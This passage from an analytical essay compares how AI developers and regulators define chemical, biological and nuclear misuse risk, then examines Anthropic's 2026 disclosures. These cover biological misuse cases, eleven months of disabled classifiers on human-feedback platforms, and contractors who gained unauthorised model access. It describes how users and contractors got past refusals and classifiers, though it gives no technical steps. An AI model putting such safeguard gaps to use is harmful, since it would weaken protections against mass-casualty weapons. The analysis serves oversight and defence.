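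Google publishes more evidence when it releases a model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about one page to the CBRN threat model, five to tests against the upper level and one to tests against the lower, and also covers independent testing. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching CBRN uplift level 1 for "biological information risks", according to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. So biology alone can bring a model close to a threshold that formally covers four weapon types. The report's section on attempts to defeat the safeguards is headed "Chemical & Biological Harm", which suggests that Google tests these two types more thoroughly than the others.

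Mowshowitz welcomes the length of the 217-page report but complains that it often gives scores without any way to tell what they mean.

### Meta's outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, begins with the result to prevent. Meta proceeds in four steps:

1. It chooses catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a certain kind of weapon to a certain kind of attacker.
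2. It works out scenarios that could lead to each outcome.
3. It identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute to those scenarios.
4. It tests the model for those abilities.

Meta uses this order because the outcomes stay the same while models' abilities change. An outcome must meet four criteria, which closely match OpenAI's five but do not require the risk to be measurable. Google also works from paths to harm towards capability levels, but Meta publishes more of the intermediate steps.

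It lists three chemical and biological outcomes:

- People with low or moderate skill gain access to known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled groups gain access to weapons equivalent to the high-impact ones already known.
- Highly skilled groups develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

The second outcome covers the case that falls between Anthropic's two thresholds, a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo that wants a known weapon.

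Despite its name, Meta's method does not start from a measured outcome. Meta does not say how many deaths make a weapon "medium-impact" or "high-impact", and it describes catastrophic harm only as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It lists five scenarios for the three outcomes but withholds their individual steps for security reasons. Meta draws on expert workshops, published research, serious incidents and near misses, but it cites no attack data for its chemical and biological outcomes.

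The published numbers concern safeguards. For example, Meta would require a model that needs protection to refuse or safely answer a set of biological questions at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers try to get around its refusals. Meta does not explain how those percentages would change the likelihood of an attack.

Meta does not keep all four weapon types in scope either. It sets no threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, which it places among emerging risks that need more research. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it cites the difficulty of obtaining materials, but it explicitly applies that argument only to nuclear weapons.

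### Comparing the frameworks

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent.

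Stelling and colleagues divide risk identification into classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and risk modelling, which describes how a danger turns into harm. The median score for the three parts together was 16 percent, and the best practices combined would have scored 47 percent. They also expect a company to use its risk model to justify its thresholds, by showing why a given set of safeguards keeps the remaining risk below an agreed limit. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating that limit, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Google and Meta have published new versions since then, but neither has quantified the harm it means.

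The scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues did not assess the quality of the commitments or whether companies keep them. They based their criteria on an earlier proposal by a group that included one of them, Siméon Campos, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a policy should contain. The gap between the median and the combined best practices is harder to dismiss, because each practice in that total had already been adopted by at least one company.

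A published threat model can also be too narrow. One pathway to a chemical attack cannot represent all chemical weapons, since a different weapon, attacker or target may require different skills. Amazon's trial was too narrow in this way because it used one scenario per weapon type. Its finding of no material uplift for biological weapons applies only to one biological attack by one kind of person. Meta's five scenarios are broader, but nobody outside the company can check them without the individual steps.

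### What the law fixes

Two sets of rules define CBRN risk instead of leaving the definition to each company. One is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists include giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so, as in Amazon's trial, a company cannot discount its model's contribution because rival models provide the same information.

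The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them always to assess four risks, one of which is that a model enables CBRN attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to get started and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The code also lists historical incident data among the information companies can gather. It lets companies define their own levels of acceptable risk and gives no casualty or damage figure, whereas Californian law sets both the scope and the severity of the risks it covers.

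| Definition | Weapon types | Smallest harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All four | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| EU code of practice | All four | No figure |
| Amazon's trial | All four | 100 casualties (for nuclear, acquiring and moving material) |
| Google's upper level | All four | "Severe", no figure |
| Meta's framework | Chemical and biological | "Catastrophic", no figure |
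| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Chemical and biological | Comparable to COVID-19 |

The figures in California's SB 53 are low enough to compare with real attacks. The Tokyo subway attack would probably qualify under SB 53 because it injured so many people. The Oregon poisoning would easily exceed Amazon's threshold of 100 casualties but might fall just short of SB 53's, since only about 45 of the people who became ill went to hospital. The anthrax letters would meet neither casualty threshold.

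A lower death threshold also covers more frequent attacks. If deaths from these weapons followed the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to all terrorism, attacks that killed at least 50 people would be about 66 times as common (20 to the power 1.4) as attacks that killed at least 1,000. Developers could therefore test a forecast about the smaller attacks against the record much sooner.

The legal definition still leaves companies considerable freedom to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and a company may conclude that its model adds too little to the radiological danger to need a threshold. OpenAI has no radiological threshold, although the document explaining how it complies with SB 53 uses almost the same figures as the law. As Stelling and colleagues explain, the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but what counts as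 a violation is unclear. A company that has published no radiological threshold has few specific commitments on radiological weapons to violate.

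## What misuse attempts on AI services add to the record

Attack databases cover people who came to the attention of police, courts or journalists. AI developers also have records of what people ask their models to do, which can include projects that no newspaper ever reports. But a request is much further from an attack than a plot is, and the same request can come from an attacker or a vaccine researcher.

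Two disclosures by Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how useful this record is. In August, the company disclosed that for eleven months it had run no biological classifiers on about 133 million exchanges. In September, it described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons.

### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. Its five biological cases all involved people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

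| Case | Apparent user | Use of Claude | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists on a reseller's platform, with work planned at a military institute | Grant application | Blocked the application, but not later editing of research documents |
| 2 | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Weeks of planning and data analysis for virus research | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
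| 3 | A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | Complete grant application for virus research, in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Toxin research with a stated medical aim | Mostly did not block it |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Toxin research and progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic discovered the first case when a classifier blocked the grant application. Concerned that the application named a military institute, the company investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. In the third case, login records connected the account to a group that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its regional rules, and learned about the state programmes from what the users had typed.

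The headline of WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (2026), an Associated Press story, fits the first two cases better than the other three. Even in the first case, the platform's operator regained access within days of the ban, and the research continued.

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm. Its suspicion rests on the subject of the research, the institutions involved and the users' efforts to hide. Those efforts are weak evidence, because anyone in an excluded country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. The fifth researcher told Claude to keep the description of the toxins vague in official progress reports, which is harder to explain, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unfinished work secret.

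A sincere answer from the user might not settle the question either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to make such judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

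The company estimates that the second researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have given. It treats the five cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states want to use American models and routinely get around the rules to do so, but not as evidence that an attack is near.

### What other companies have disclosed

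Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no other private company had publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its services to develop biological weapons. The Next Web similarly wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about safeguard failures. OpenAI and Google may still have found such cases, since companies can report them privately, as Anthropic did when it gave its findings on the first case to governments and the other affected AI developers.

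Both rivals have published warnings about another kind of misuse, in which competitors copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. A company that says nothing about biology may therefore have found no cases, may not have looked, or may consider the subject too sensitive to discuss.

The lack of other disclosures matters because users move between services. The platform in the first case used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. One project can therefore appear in the records of two companies, or only in the records of a company that publishes nothing. If Anthropic sees fewer suspicious requests after improving its safeguards, the attackers may have moved to another service.

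### Why the cases are not a base rate

The five cases in nine months can't be turned into a yearly rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new and says that they are not typical. It also gives a broader count of about 35 research efforts, from a search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile state institutions. Multiplying that count by twelve would not give the number of misuse attempts per year, because most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science and a project that lasted all year would be counted twelve times.

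Nobody outside the company can work out what share of users these cases represent. Accounts are a poor measure of people, because one person can open many and one of the resellers' accounts served more than a dozen customers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that figure covers every kind of violation. Some bans are also mistakes. Anthropic granted about 1,700 of the 52,000 appeals against bans that users filed in the second half of 2025.

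Even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless users when real attackers are rare. In an invented example, a service has ten million users, ten of whom are planning a biological attack. Its detector catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless users. That is about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is an attacker. A company that counted every flag as an attempt would overstate the number of attempts about a thousandfold.

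A detector also finds mainly what it was designed to find. Anthropic built the classifier in these cases to stop novices from making known weapons, so it mostly let through the toxin research in the last two cases, which was expert work on new compounds. The search that found 35 research efforts covered state institutions, so it could not have found a lone novice. None of the five published cases resembles the person with basic training at the centre of the CB-1 threat model, but that is weak evidence that such people are not trying. Anthropic found state-linked scientists partly because it was looking for them, and it will probably find more if it looks harder.

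The number of flags can also change when users' behaviour does not. The narrower biology classifier that Anthropic introduced for Fable 5 flags far fewer harmless requests than the original did, so the switch could look like a fall in attempted misuse on a chart of flags.

The cases a company misses probably differ from the ones it finds. Anthropic argues that users who talk openly about harm are usually unsophisticated, because more capable people make their requests look like normal research. Public databases can also miss plots that governments keep secret, but their compilers can compare several sources. The September cases have only one source, which chose the examples, judged them and withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

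### Eleven months without classifiers

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, then train on the ratings. Anthropic gets much of this feedback through outside vendors. It first released models with blocking biological classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

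The cause was a software setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. The company still had transcripts of the conversations, but no flags showing which ones to read.

In May 2025, Anthropic said that it vetted users itself before exempting them from the classifiers. Contrary to that description, the feedback workers were exempt even though only the vendors had vetted them. Many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

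After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the workers had written for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62 of the unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

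The review is reasonable evidence that no one openly pursued a weapons project outside red-teaming, but weaker evidence about the red-teamers. Finding nothing in 30 random transcripts is compatible with up to about 35 concerning ones among the 378, by a calculation like the rule of three. An attacker would also have been hardest to notice in red-teaming, because asking for dangerous information was part of the job.

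Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that this reasoning relies on the company's assumption that an attacker needs help over weeks. But a worker could have held many short conversations, since access lasted for months and workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. Reviewers who judged each transcript separately could miss a project spread over dozens of them, unless they also grouped the transcripts by worker.

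### Why the risk rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low in February 2026, without considering the human-feedback platforms. In August it raised the rating to low and changed the February rating to match. The higher rating therefore corrects an earlier mistake and does not mean that the danger grew between the two reports.

Anthropic could raise the rating without any evidence of misuse because a risk rating also covers what could have happened. A bank that finds its vault has been unlocked for eleven months has to revise its estimate of the risk of theft, even if no money is missing, and has reason to check its other doors. Anthropic likewise wrote that similar failures it does not know about had become more likely.

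The absence of misuse is weak evidence of how dangerous the gap was, because so few people want to carry out such an attack. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million people with biology doctorates would try to start an epidemic in a given year. Even at that rate, a random group of 50,000 people would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of including one, so the review would probably have found nothing however weak the controls were. The chance that the group included an attacker could be higher, since someone who knew about the gap might have applied for a job to exploit it.

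Mowshowitz agrees that the likelihood of other gaps is the right concern, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. He now thinks that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a route that the classifiers never covered. Such routes are a problem for the reasoning behind ASL-3, which focuses on making jailbreaks rare and short-lived, because a novice with a feedback job would have had reliable help for months without needing a jailbreak.

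In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip, after its own monitoring had missed it. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of finding out. It reviewed the logs and found no reason to think the risk was high.

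### What developers can revise

Misuse data can correct a threat model's assumptions about who the attackers are. Anthropic has done this for hacking by studying 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that how well they organise AI tools into a larger operation matters more. It then updated its classifiers to look for the most dangerous users. Five biological cases are too few to support a general finding like that, but they do show that a category is missing. The resellers had no apparent interest in weapons but gave access to people Anthropic had tried to exclude, and none of the six attributes in Zhang's scheme for describing attackers covers this kind of intermediary.

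A company can also learn from the data which subjects it fails to monitor. After finding several groups that used Claude to develop conventional weapons, Anthropic introduced classifiers for powerful explosives and weapons development. For the toxin cases, by contrast, it argues that no classifier can reliably separate medical research from weapons research at this level, so advanced biological help should go only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

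Vetting would have helped with the feedback workers, whose screening Anthropic had left to its vendors, but less with the scientists in the September cases. A check would probably have confirmed that the scientists held real research posts, but it could not have established what their governments would do with their results.

Anthropic also wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can connect requests that look harmless individually. rud.is compares this to the usual argument for keeping security logs, but points out the drawback for customers who chose the service because it stored nothing. Thirty days would also cover only part of a project that lasts for months.

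### What the data leave open

None of this evidence helps to estimate severity. Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of the biological cases, and a transcript cannot show how many people a finished weapon would harm. Severity estimates still rely mainly on data from natural epidemics and past attacks.

Anthropic can learn almost as little from the data about whether misuse attempts succeed, because it sees what people write but not what happens in their laboratories. It inferred from research documents that the first project had gone beyond a funding proposal, and from the labels on data files that the second researcher's group probably had the virus. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much slower the same scientists would have been without Claude.

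A company can sometimes learn much more, as in one of the conventional weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons and then test-fired a rocket. Anthropic learned that the test had apparently failed when the group came back within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that did not depend on Claude, so the company could not tell whether the ban had slowed the programme.
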